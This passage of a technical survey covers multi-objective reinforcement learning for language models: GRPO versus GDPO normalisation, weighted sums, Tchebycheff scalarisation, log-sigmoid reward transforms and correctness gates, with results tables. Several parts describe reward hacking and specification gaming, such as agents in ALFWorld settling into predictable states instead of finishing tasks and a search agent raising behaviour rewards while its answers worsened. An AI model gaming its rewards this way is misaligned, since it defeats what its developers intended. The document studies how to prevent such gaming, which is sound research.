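|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Before | 84.3% | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| | GRPO | 83.6% | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| | GDPO | 86.2% | 29.4% | 6.5% |
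| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Before | 93.6% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| | GRPO | 94.1% | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| | GDPO | 93.9% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Before | 94.6% | 63.7% | 71.3% |
| | GRPO | 93.9% | 54.6% | 2.5% |
| | GDPO | 93.9% | 56.9% | 0.1% |

Across three models and five mathematics tests, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of the fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four and level in one. It kept more answers within the limit in all fifteen. GRPO never led by more than 0.9 points in accuracy. GDPO's largest lead was 6.3 points, on AIME, a competition set of only 30 problems, where one problem is worth 3.3 points.

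Training with either method made all three models less accurate on AIME, though the losses were smaller with GDPO (0.4 to 6.8 points) than with GRPO (5.2 to 9.1). Hard competition problems often need long reasoning, and the length reward favours short answers whether or not they are correct. The same paper tries changing the weight of the length reward and giving it only to correct answers, a form of gate that a later section covers.

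### What dividing by the spread does to the target

GDPO gives reward i an effective weight of w_i/σ_i(x) on prompt x, where σ_i(x) is the reward's standard deviation among the responses to that prompt. This weight varies between prompts and changes as the model learns, so GDPO does not maximise one fixed weighted sum.

If a reward is 0 or 1 and the model earns it with probability p, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the reward by this standard deviation turns a nominal weight of 1 into an effective weight of 2 when the model succeeds half the time, 3.3 when it succeeds 10% of the time and 10 when it succeeds 1% of the time. The effective weights at success rates of 90% and 99% are also 3.3 and 10, so the last few failures on an almost mastered objective receive extra weight too.

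Suppose that in a group of four responses, only the first earns reward 1, the second and third earn reward 2, and the fourth earns neither. The first three have the same total, so GRPO gives each an advantage of 0.5. GDPO gives the first 0.63 and the next two 0.37, before normalising across the batch, only because fewer responses earned reward 1. This difference is useful if reward 1 is rare because its objective is hard and important, but harmful if the objective is minor or the reward model occasionally gives points by mistake.

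Rare successes don't necessarily dominate training, because there are few of them. According to *Don't Let Gains FADE*, the average update from a prompt with a binary reward and success rate p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and to p(1 − p) when it doesn't. A prompt with a 10% success rate therefore contributes 60% as much as one with a 50% success rate with the division, and 36% as much without it.

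For binary rewards and large groups, it is possible to write down what GDPO maximises, leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty. Dividing the gradient of p by √(p(1 − p)) gives the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p). GDPO thus replaces the weighted sum of success rates, Σ w_i p_i(x), with

Σ_i w_i · 2 arcsin(√p_i(x))

averaged over prompts. This function rises most steeply near 0% and 100%, so training gives the most credit for an objective's first successes and for removing its last failures.

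GDPO also lets one objective compensate for another. Two responses in the same group get the same advantage if their rescaled rewards have the same sum. The division only changes how much of one reward is needed to make up for a shortfall in the other.

A developer who wants only to correct for accidental differences in scale can measure each reward's standard deviation once, over many prompts, and always divide that reward by the same number. This keeps the weights fixed, so the formula for the optimum still applies.

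*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation, which it interprets as an adaptive step size that lets the algorithm take larger steps on prompts where rewards vary little. The drawback is that updates become noisier. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in a prompt's update. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples it, other things being equal.

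### When small rewards take over

The worst problems occur when every response to a prompt fails at the main task, because the division then scales up whatever small differences remain.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied this with agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based environment called ALFWorld. Completing a task earned 10 points. At each step, the agent also predicted what it would see next and earned a small reward when its predictions improved. If s_i is attempt i's total improvement and λ the weight of this extra reward, then in a group of failed attempts GRPO computes approximately

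(λs_i − λ · mean(s)) / (λ · std(s)) = (s_i − mean(s)) / std(s)

The weight cancels, so shrinking the extra reward doesn't weaken its effect in these groups until it is about as small as other differences, such as penalties for invalid actions.

Wang tried λ at 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and each time the success rate ended at 0% or 1%. The agents had learned to stay in situations they could predict almost perfectly instead of completing tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of training without the extra reward.

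GDPO is less prone to this problem because it applies the weights after normalising each reward. In a group of failed attempts, a reward with a weight of 0.01 keeps that weight, and the batch step doesn't cancel the weight as long as other prompts in the batch have some successes. But the extra reward may still not help. In ALFWorld and an online shopping environment, Wang found no way of adding the prediction reward that measurably beat the matching baseline.

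Length penalties can go wrong in the same way. Suppose two wrong answers have 1,000 and 1,001 tokens, and the penalty is 0.0001 points per token. GRPO gives the shorter answer an advantage of about 0.7 and the longer one about −0.7, almost the same as if they had 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) identifies this as one way training can collapse. Once the model writes wrong answers of nearly equal length, dividing by the standard deviation produces sudden large updates that push it towards writing almost nothing.

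*AMDKernelVault* (2026) reports that training collapsed when models were being taught to write programs for AMD graphics processors. A program earned 0.4 for compiling, 1.0 for correct results and up to 1.5 for speed. Early on, most attempts earned 0 or 0.4, and the division used to normalise rewards turned small differences into large, unstable updates. Removing the division solved the problem.

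This seems to contradict the tool-calling experiment, in which removing the division left the model with 0% correct format. The difference probably comes from the rewards. The kernel rewards were of similar size and built on one another, since a program has to compile before it can be correct. In tool calling, the format reward was small compared with the correctness reward and had little influence without the division. Developers who remove the division therefore need to set the reward scales carefully.

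### Later comparisons

Some later work supports separate normalisation. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion language models, which can write several tokens at once, to be both accurate and fast. Without separate normalisation, training on the mathematics set GSM8K was noisier and slower, and peaked at a lower reward. Apple's *BalCapRL* reports better image captions with GDPO's normalisation than with GRPO. Its rewards for correctness, coverage and language quality are continuous, so the benefit isn't limited to binary rewards.

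A comparison on code generation is less favourable. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on seven rewards, including ones for valid syntax, passing all the tests and running fast. The table shows the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
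| 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO made almost no difference except at the largest size. CorrGRPO, which did best, subtracts the group mean from the weighted sum of rewards, as GRPO does, but divides by the square root of the sum of all pairwise correlations between the rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. For two rewards, this divisor is 1.41 if they are uncorrelated and 2 if they are perfectly correlated. Every response in a group has the same divisor, so the method keeps the weights that the developer set and only changes how much each prompt counts. Its gains therefore can't come from a better balance between rewards within a group. If two rewards of different sizes move in exactly opposite directions, the divisor is almost zero and the advantages become enormous.

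GDPO normalises each reward separately, which gives the rewards equal influence only if they are uncorrelated, or at least equally correlated with one another. For example, if two of three rewards are duplicates and the third is uncorrelated with them, the formula from Ichihara and colleagues gives a correlation with the advantage of 0.89 for each duplicate and 0.45 for the third reward.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes four failed attempts to train a search agent with separately normalised rewards. The agent was rewarded for correct answers and for basing them on its sources, and penalised for cost, redundant searches and excessive actions. None of the attempts beat an earlier run that used a single combined reward. Verma attributes this to correlation between the signals, and argues that good searches tend to cost more, so the separate signals partly cancelled each other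 out.

These runs are weak evidence against GDPO. Verma's method shares its initials but is a separate implementation, one run crashed, another ran out of memory, and several changed more than the normalisation. Verma's notes also suggest a simpler problem, that the minor rewards diluted the signal for correct answers. Separate normalisation makes this likely when the weights are equal, because it gives a small penalty the same spread as the main reward. Lower weights on the minor rewards can offset this. *SAW* (2026), covered later, adjusts the weights to the stage of training.

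## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

When the choice is between fixed options, a weighted sum misses "non-convex" parts of the Pareto front, however the developer sets the weights. This is mostly untrue for the average rewards of a language model, because the model can give different answers to the same prompt. Papers on multi-objective alignment often warn about the problem anyway, and *One Model, Many Goals* gives it as a reason for using a different way of combining objectives. Weighted sums can still miss useful trade-offs, but usually for other reasons.

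### Supported points

Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and a model has only three possible answers. A is accurate but too technical to follow, B is clear but wrong, and C is a simplified answer that is partly accurate and fairly clear. Their rewards for accuracy and clarity are:

A (1, 0), B (0, 1), C (0.4, 0.4)

Suppose answer A scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for clarity, B scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for clarity, and C scores 0.4 for both. No answer beats another on both properties, so all three are on the Pareto front of single answers. With a weight of w on accuracy and 1 − w on clarity, the weighted sum is w for A, 1 − w for B and 0.4 for C. At least one of w and 1 − w is always 0.5 or more, so C never has the highest weighted sum.

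On a chart of accuracy against clarity, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the weighted sum means sliding this line outwards as far as it can go while still touching an available point. A point is called supported if the line touches it last for some choice of non-negative weights. C lies below the segment from A to B, which passes through (0.5, 0.5), so the sliding line always touches A or B last. If C scored (0.6, 0.6), it would lie above the segment, and equal weights would select it.

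### Why averages have no dents

A model that gives A half the time and B half the time has average rewards of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than C on both objectives. The same trick works in general, because the average reward is linear in the model's probabilities:

J_i(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r_i(x, y)

If a new model behaves like π_a with probability α and like π_b otherwise, its average reward on each objective i is αJ_i(π_a) + (1 − α)J_i(π_b). Any point on the straight line between two achievable points is therefore also achievable, so the set of achievable points is convex. The set is still convex when rewards are averaged over many prompts.

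Every point on the edge of a convex set lies on a straight line (or a plane, with more objectives) that has the whole set on one side. If the point is Pareto-optimal, this line corresponds to non-negative weights. So if all randomised models are available, every Pareto-optimal average is supported.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for problems with many steps, where each action also affects later situations. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that the achievable set in such problems had an irregular shape, which was the main reason for thinking that weighted sums were too weak. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and policies that can choose actions at random. The paper also shows that any optimum of the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal if all the weights are positive. If a weight is zero, training ignores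 that objective and may leave it worse than necessary.

The argument is simpler for text because a model can generate a given sequence of tokens in only one way. A model that can represent any next-token distribution can reproduce a mixture of two other models exactly. After each partial answer, it averages their next-token probabilities, giving more weight to the model that was more likely to have written the text so far.

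### Flat stretches and the KL penalty

Even if a point is supported, training may not reach it. The front between A and B is a straight line, and weights alone can't select a point in the middle of it. With weights of 0.5 each, A, B and every mixture of the two have a weighted sum of 0.5, so maximising the sum doesn't favour the balanced mixture over always answering A. With any other weights, the optimum is always answering A or always answering B.

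Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a small problem with two situations and two actions in each. The front of values from one starting situation has corners at (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2), joined by straight lines. The first corner is optimal if the weight on the first objective is below 1/6, the second if it is between 1/6 and 1/2, and the third if it is above 1/2. Of nine evenly spaced weights from 0.1 to 0.9, one leads to the first corner, three to the second and four to the third, while 0.5 gives a tie. Points between the corners require choosing actions at random, and each is optimal only at a weight of exactly 1/6 or 1/2.

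A nearly flat front would also explain the lopsided results in He and colleagues' fishing task.

To fix the problem, Lu and colleagues add a strongly concave term to the reward, such as the entropy of the policy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more actions. This bends the flat stretches outwards, so each weight vector has exactly one optimal outcome, which changes smoothly with the weights. In four simulated robot tasks, their method did better than weighted-sum methods without the extra term. On one of the tasks, strengthening the term made training faster and steadier up to a point, but the highest strength tested lowered the final performance.

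The KL penalty in RLHF has the same effect, since it is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a term linear in the probabilities. The earlier formula for the optimum therefore gives a single model for each weight vector. In the medicine example, with equal weights, equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the optimal model gives A and B 42% of the time each and C 16%. The average reward is 0.48 on each objective, slightly below the 0.5 possible without the penalty.

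The KL penalty doesn't create dents in the trade-off curve either. KL divergence is convex, so a mixture of two models has a penalty no larger than the weighted average of theirs. The mixture's penalised rewards are therefore on or above the straight line between those of the two models. If developers remove the penalty, as Mistral did for *Magistral*, a weight vector may have more than one optimum.

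### Evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced results

With a small β, the optimum is unique but can still change abruptly. Leaving out C and keeping the reference probabilities equal, the optimal probability of answering A is σ((2w − 1)/β):

| Weight on accuracy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A, β = 0.1 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
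| Probability of A, β = 1 | 35% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% |

With β at 0.1, nearly all the change in how often A appears happens between weights of 0.3 and 0.7. A developer would need weights of about 0.445, 0.5 and 0.555 to get A 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. With β at 1, evenly spaced weights give evenly spaced frequencies, but none of them are close to 0% or 100%.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, derive how fast the result moves along the front as the weight w changes. For two objectives and a single prompt, the speed is

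v(w) = (1/β) · √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r₁ − r₂)

The variance is over the answers of the model that is optimal for w, and the distance is in KL-penalised rewards. The square root only varies between 0.71 and 1, so for a given β most of the unevenness comes from the variance. A small change in the weight has a large effect when the model often gives answers that favour different objectives. It has little effect when the model almost always gives the same answer, because the difference between the two rewards then hardly varies.

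SURF uses this idea to choose better weights. It starts with evenly spaced weights, briefly trains a model for each, and measures the distances between neighbouring results. It then moves the weights so that the next results should be equally far apart, continues training from the existing models, and repeats the process. This puts more weights where the outcome changes quickly as the weights change.

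Jiang and colleagues tested this by using PPO to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for summary quality and another for factual accuracy. They compared SURF with evenly spaced weights, using the same amount of PPO training for each model. The largest gap between neighbouring results was 5.9 times the smallest with evenly spaced weights and 2.9 times with SURF. This ratio is very noisy, with a standard deviation of 5.4 for SURF across ten test batches. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, was 0.65 with evenly spaced weights and 0.30 with SURF.

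Hypervolume, the area the results cover relative to a fixed reference point, rose from 3.76 to 4.03, an increase of less than one standard deviation. SURF therefore improved the spacing on this task more clearly than the quality of the models.

The benefit was larger in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem in which an agent trades treasure value against travel time. The ratio of the largest gap to the smallest fell from 17.2 to 1.5, and hypervolume roughly doubled. The convergence proof covers only two objectives, and Jiang and colleagues leave fronts with more to future work.

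### Tchebycheff scalarisation

The usual alternative for fronts with dents is Tchebycheff scalarisation, which focuses on whichever objective is furthest from its ideal value, after weighting. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, write it as

max_π min_i λ_i (J_i(π) − z_i)

Here λ_i is the weight of objective i, and z is an ideal point that is at least as good on each objective as anything achievable. Every difference J_i − z_i is therefore zero or negative, and the formula minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from z.

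With (1, 1) as the ideal point and equal weights, A and B in the medicine example each fall short by 1 on one objective, while C falls short by 0.6 on both. If the model always had to give the same answer, Tchebycheff scalarisation would select C. On the chart, points with the same Tchebycheff score form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and the corner can reach a point in a dent, such as C.

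The weights also give more direct control over the balance between objectives than those in a weighted sum, as long as the ideal point is realistic. To aim for a result that falls short of that point by 0.2 on accuracy and 0.6 on clarity, a developer would use weights of 0.75 and 0.25, because both weighted shortfalls are then 0.15. However, improving any objective other than the worst doesn't raise the score, so two models can tie even if one is better on some objective and no worse on the rest.

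If the model can mix its answers, Tchebycheff scalarisation no longer selects C, because a half-and-half mixture of A and B falls short by only 0.5 on each average. Since the achievable averages form a convex set, this mixture also maximises some weighted sum. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this connection to maximise the smallest average reward. Its method finds the weights that minimise the best achievable weighted sum. In the medicine example, the best weighted sum is the larger of w and 1 − w, which is lowest at w = 0.5. Its value there, 0.5, is also the highest possible value of the smaller average. But A and B tie at those weights, so the weights don't determine how often to give each answer.

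*Panacea* compares weighted sums with Tchebycheff scalarisation on helpfulness and harmlessness, using DPO losses. Weighted sums gave slightly higher hypervolume on a model based on Llama 1 (0.322 versus 0.317) and on one based on Llama 2 (0.337 versus 0.334), and their results were more evenly spread on both. The convexity argument predicts this, although two models and one dataset can't rule out non-convex regions of the Pareto front elsewhere.

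Tchebycheff scalarisation may still help with training. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines it with a learned value estimate and shows how to explore different trade-offs systematically. With suitable learning rates, the number of samples needed for each trade-off grows roughly with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. The number of samples also depends on the smallest weight in the weight vector.

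### Limited networks and imperfect training

The convexity argument assumes the model can produce any distribution over answers, but a real network can represent only some of them. If a network could only learn to always give A, always B or always C, the dent would return, and no weighted sum would lead to C. Decoding that always picks the most likely token also prevents the model from mixing answers to a single prompt. The model can still favour accuracy on some prompts and clarity on others, which fills in much of the dent when the rewards are averaged over many prompts.

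*Panacea* trains one model that takes the weights as an input, by a method covered later. Zhong and colleagues prove that it recovers the whole Pareto front with either weighted sums or Tchebycheff scalarisation, under two assumptions:

- For every weight vector, the model reaches the maximum of the combined objective.
- The model can represent every possible distribution over answers.

Zhong and colleagues consider these assumptions easy to satisfy, but the first requires perfect training and a network flexible enough to be optimal for every weighting at once. The theorem therefore mostly restates the convexity argument and doesn't show that actual training will cover the front.

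The proof also has a small mistake, because it assumes that the objective of a mixture of two models equals the average of their objectives. That is true for plain average rewards but not for a KL penalty or a DPO loss. The conclusion still holds for penalised rewards, because a mixture does at least as well as the average. For DPO, mixing the probabilities can make the loss worse than the average, but averaging the log-probabilities and rescaling gives a model whose loss is no higher than the average, because the DPO loss is convex in the log-probabilities.

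An experiment in the same paper suggests that imperfect training matters. Zhong and colleagues' single Panacea model produced a better front than 11 separate models they trained with RLHF for different balances of helpfulness and harmlessness, although researchers often treat separate training as an upper limit on performance. If all 11 runs had reached their optimum, a single model could at best have matched them on the penalised objective. However, the chart shows rewards without the penalty, so Panacea may also have gained by moving further from the reference model.

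In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) point out that runs with different weights can also end up at similar local maxima. Their objective is a reward-weighted log-likelihood, which is concave in the model's probabilities, so such local maxima would have to come from how the network's parameters determine those probabilities. They avoid separate runs by training several versions of the model together, five by default, and maximising the hypervolume they cover as a group. A version that duplicates another adds nothing to the hypervolume, so training favours versions that differ.

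Gradient-based methods often guarantee only a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change to the parameters improves all the objectives at once. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) proves that its algorithm reaches such a point. Pareto stationarity is necessary for Pareto optimality but not sufficient, because a larger change to the parameters might still improve every objective.

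*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, studies models that take the desired balance of helpfulness and harmlessness as an input. It attributes their limited range to two problems. Conflicting gradients make the model's behaviour inconsistent across weightings (the "optimization gap"), and a weighted sum can't recover non-convex parts of the trade-off (the "geometric gap"). Fixing only one of these was not enough in the paper's experiments, so its method uses both meta-learning, which trains the model to adapt well to different weightings, and a way of combining rewards that can reach the non-convex parts.

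The average rewards that all possible models can reach form a set with no dents, so the geometric gap can't come from that set. If the experiments found a dent, it must have come from what the network could represent, what training found, or a measure other than average reward. The two gaps are therefore hard to separate, and a larger network or better training might reduce both. Lu and Jiang found that interference between objectives persisted across many ways of combining rewards, which also suggests that training is a major cause. A later section covers weights that change during training to counter this interference.

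### When every response matters

The convexity argument is about averages, but each person reads only one answer. If a model gives A half the time and B the other half, half its readers get an accurate answer they can't understand, and the rest get a clear answer that is wrong. Someone who needs both accuracy and clarity would prefer C. The table compares four ways of behaving.

| Behaviour | Average rewards | Equally weighted sum | Smaller of the two averages | Average of each answer's smaller reward |
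|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B, half the time each | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last two columns differ only in the order of averaging and taking the minimum. Averaging each reward first favours the mixture, because A's accuracy makes up for B's errors. Taking the minimum for each answer first favours C, because A and B both score zero. Tchebycheff scalarisation can follow either order, so a developer who uses it to guarantee that every answer is acceptable has to apply it to each answer separately.

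*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) studies the second kind of goal, the expected scalarised return, which is the average of a non-linear function of the total rewards from each attempt. In general, this goal is harder to optimise than a weighted sum because the best next action can depend on the rewards collected so far. For example, an agent that has already earned plenty of one reward may do better to pursue another.

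This is less of a problem in RLHF when the reward models score only complete answers. The developer can compute the minimum of the scores and give it to PPO as an ordinary reward. If the reference policy gives each answer equal probability and β is 0.1, the optimal policy then produces C 96% of the time, compared with 16% under the equally weighted sum.

The better order depends on what the developer wants. If the objectives are answer quality and computing cost, developers often care about the average length, so a few long answers do little harm if the others are short. For accuracy and clarity, or helpfulness and safety, success on one answer rarely makes up for failure on another.

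But the minimum gives an answer scoring (0.4, 1) no more reward than C, so training does not encourage improvements in whichever property already scores higher. Softer functions, such as a sum of log-sigmoids, still reward these improvements while penalising a very low score on either property.

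## Requiring every property: transformed rewards, gates and constraints

A sum of log-sigmoids is one of several ways to train for every property at once. Developers can also count one reward only when another is high enough, set minimum levels for the model to reach, or train for whichever objective or group of people is doing worst. Shifting a reward's zero doesn't affect training on a weighted sum, but these methods all need a level that counts as good enough, or at least a common zero, and choosing it causes many of their practical difficulties.

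### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang and colleagues start from a goal: the model should produce the responses that the reference model would give if it gave only good ones. Let G = 1 mean that a response is good. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of good responses is

p(y|x, G = 1) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · p(G = 1|x, y)

The target distribution is proportional to π_ref(y|x) p(G = 1|x, y)^(1/β), where G = 1 means that the response is good and the exponent 1/β controls how strongly training favours good responses. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimum for any reward u is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(u/β), so it matches the target if u = log p(G = 1|x, y).

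The next step is to define "good". Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of the reference response. With several properties, the response has to be good on all of them. If the judgements are independent, their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add up:

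u(x, y) = Σ_i log σ(r_i(x, y) − r_i,ref(x))

The independence assumption applies to judgements of one fixed response to one prompt. Helpfulness and harmlessness can still conflict across responses.

In the earlier example, one response beats the references with probability 0.9 on each property, and another with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw rewards have the same sum. With the transform, the first has a 0.81 chance of being good on both and the second about 0.45, so training favours the first by 1.8 to 1 when β is 1 and by about 390 to 1 when β is 0.1.

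The independence assumption hardly matters in this example. The probability of being good on both properties is between 0.8 and 0.9 for the first response and between 0.44 and 0.45 for the second, regardless of how the judgements depend on each other. The assumption matters more for mediocre responses. If a response has a probability of 0.6 of being good on each property, its probability of being good on both could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, and the formula gives 0.36.

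The slope of log σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that the response loses to the reference. For the second response, the slopes are 0.55 and 0.01, so a small improvement on the weak property raises the transformed reward 55 times as much as the same improvement on the strong one. Again with β at 1, raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its probability under the optimal policy by 10 with raw rewards but only by 1.01 with the transform. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can tell such responses apart, so they expect the transform to reduce reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward.

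The choice of reference for each reward sets the balance that weights would set in a weighted sum. If the reference for helpfulness is low, responses soon exceed it easily, so the helpfulness term flattens out and training concentrates on harmlessness.

### Experiments with the transform

Wang and colleagues tested the transform in 2024 on PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained with PPO at several KL penalty strengths. Their baseline was a weighted sum of the raw rewards, using the best of the nine weightings they tried. For helpfulness, they set the transform's reference value to an estimate of the 75th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt.

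A response counted as a success if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. The transform did better than the weighted sum at every KL divergence from the starting model. At low KL divergence, neither trained model had moved far enough for much reward hacking, so Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to better balance. At high KL divergence, the weighted sum got worse and the gap widened considerably. The transform also did better without any training, when they used the combined rewards to pick the best of up to 191 sampled responses.

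The success measure somewhat favours the transform, because it requires both properties and the transform is designed to produce both. In an ablation on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected from the earlier argument about baselines. The log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero did worse than raw rewards. Only the combination helped, but because the ablation used one objective, it doesn't show how much each part contributes to balancing two.

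A later test was less favourable to the log-sigmoid. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B on a single reward with PPO. After one pass through the data, they compared each trained model with the starting model on AlpacaEval, correcting for length. The model trained on raw rewards won 0.1% of comparisons. The log-sigmoid model won 47.6%, slightly worse than the starting model, and the model trained with a plain sigmoid, σ(r − r_ref), won 70.8%. On MT-Bench, another test of assistants, the log-sigmoid model did beat the starting model, 4.8 to 4.6.

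Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should be bounded, because extreme values make PPO's value function hard to train. The log-sigmoid has an upper bound but no lower one, and replacing it with a plain sigmoid changes the goal when there are several objectives. A sum of sigmoids is the expected number of properties on which the response is good, whereas a sum of log-sigmoids is the log-probability that it is good on all of them. If one response has probabilities of 0.01 and 1 of being good on two properties, and another has 0.5 and 0.5, their sums of sigmoids are almost equal (1.01 and 1), but their chances of being good on both are 1% and 25%.

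### Between the sum and the minimum

Other transforms have the same purpose. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) also objects that a weighted sum keeps pushing up rewards that are already satisfactory. Its transform is inspired by the Inada conditions in economics, under which the first units of a good are extremely valuable and each later unit adds less.

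*Projection Optimization* (2025) uses a family of combinations called weighted p-norms. For positive rewards, these have the form

(Σ_i α_i r_i^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

With p = 1, the weighted power mean is the weighted sum. As p approaches 0 it becomes a weighted geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. With equal weights and p = 1, a response with rewards of (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.5 and one with rewards of (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.4. They tie at p = 0.5, and the second scores higher at any lower value. The developer therefore has to choose p as well as the weights.

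Multiplying rewards is another option. *SAIL-RL* (2025) trains models that handle both images and text to decide when to reason at length. It gives separate rewards for that decision, the reasoning and the answer. If each reward is 0 or 1, the product is 1 only when all three are 1. Multiplying the rewards instead of averaging them raised scores from 46.1 to 49.4 on MathVision, from 60.7 to 63.8 on LogicVista and from 63.8 to 66.1 on MMMU.

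### Llama 2's switch between rewards

A gate states the priority as an explicit rule. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes an early example, in which PPO used either the safety score R_s or the helpfulness score R_h:

R = R_s if the prompt has a safety tag or R_s < 0.15; otherwise R = R_h

Meta tagged prompts that might lead to unsafe responses. For an untagged prompt, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.8 receives a reward of 0.8 if its safety score is 0.20, but only 0.10 if its safety score is 0.10. Meta then converted the scores to log-odds and standardised them, partly to balance them properly with the KL penalty.

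On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (precision), but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses (recall). A higher threshold would normally catch more unsafe responses but also penalise more harmless ones. The tags offer some protection against missed cases, but on a tagged prompt, a refusal and a useful safe answer earn the same reward if their safety scores are equal.

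### A lower weight or a gate

*GDPO* compares two ways of prioritizing accuracy over brevity, using DeepSeek-R1-7B and the same mathematics rewards as before, for correctness and length. The first is to lower the weight on length. Lowering it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the length limit by at most 1.3 percentage points, with either GRPO or GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised that share.

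Their explanation is that keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right, so the model learns it first unless the reward for short answers has a very small weight.

They then paid the length reward only for correct answers. The table shows the total reward for each kind of answer.

| Answer | No gate, length weight 1 | No gate, length weight 0.5 | Gate, length weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
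| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correct and too long | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

Without the gate, a short wrong answer can earn as much as a long correct one. Lowering the weight on the length reward makes wrong answers earn less, but the model still gains by shortening them. The gate removes that gain. It also prevents length from determining the update when every answer in a group is wrong, since GRPO's normalisation would otherwise amplify small differences in the length reward.

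| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | MATH accuracy | MATH answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 55.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 26.0% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 94.1% | 0.5% |
| GRPO with gate | 53.3% | 29.2% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 93.9% | 0.1% |
| GDPO with gate | 57.7% | 12.3% | 93.9% | 1.4% |

The gate raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. More answers went over the limit, mostly on the hard problems, which is reasonable if accuracy comes first. The gate helped GRPO less, raising its accuracy on only one of five mathematics tests, AIME, and lowering it on three.

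The gate also made the weights more useful for fine adjustments. Lowering the weight on the gated length reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers.

A programming experiment in the same paper shows what can happen without a gate. With GDPO, adding a reward for code that runs without errors cut the share of faulty programs on CodeContests from 13.2% to 2.5%. But the share of tests passed fell on all four benchmarks, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. A program could earn the new reward even if it failed every test.

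### When the gate stays shut

Verma also found a gate more effective than adjusting weights. The search agent had been earning more reward for good search behaviour while its answers got worse. Making the behaviour rewards depend on correctness stopped this. But Verma warns that the method needs some correct answers to begin with. The gate worked partly because the correctness score, F1, gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one.

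If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, a group of eight contains no success 92% of the time, and the gated rewards then have no effect. To avoid this, Verma suggests training the model on good examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems.

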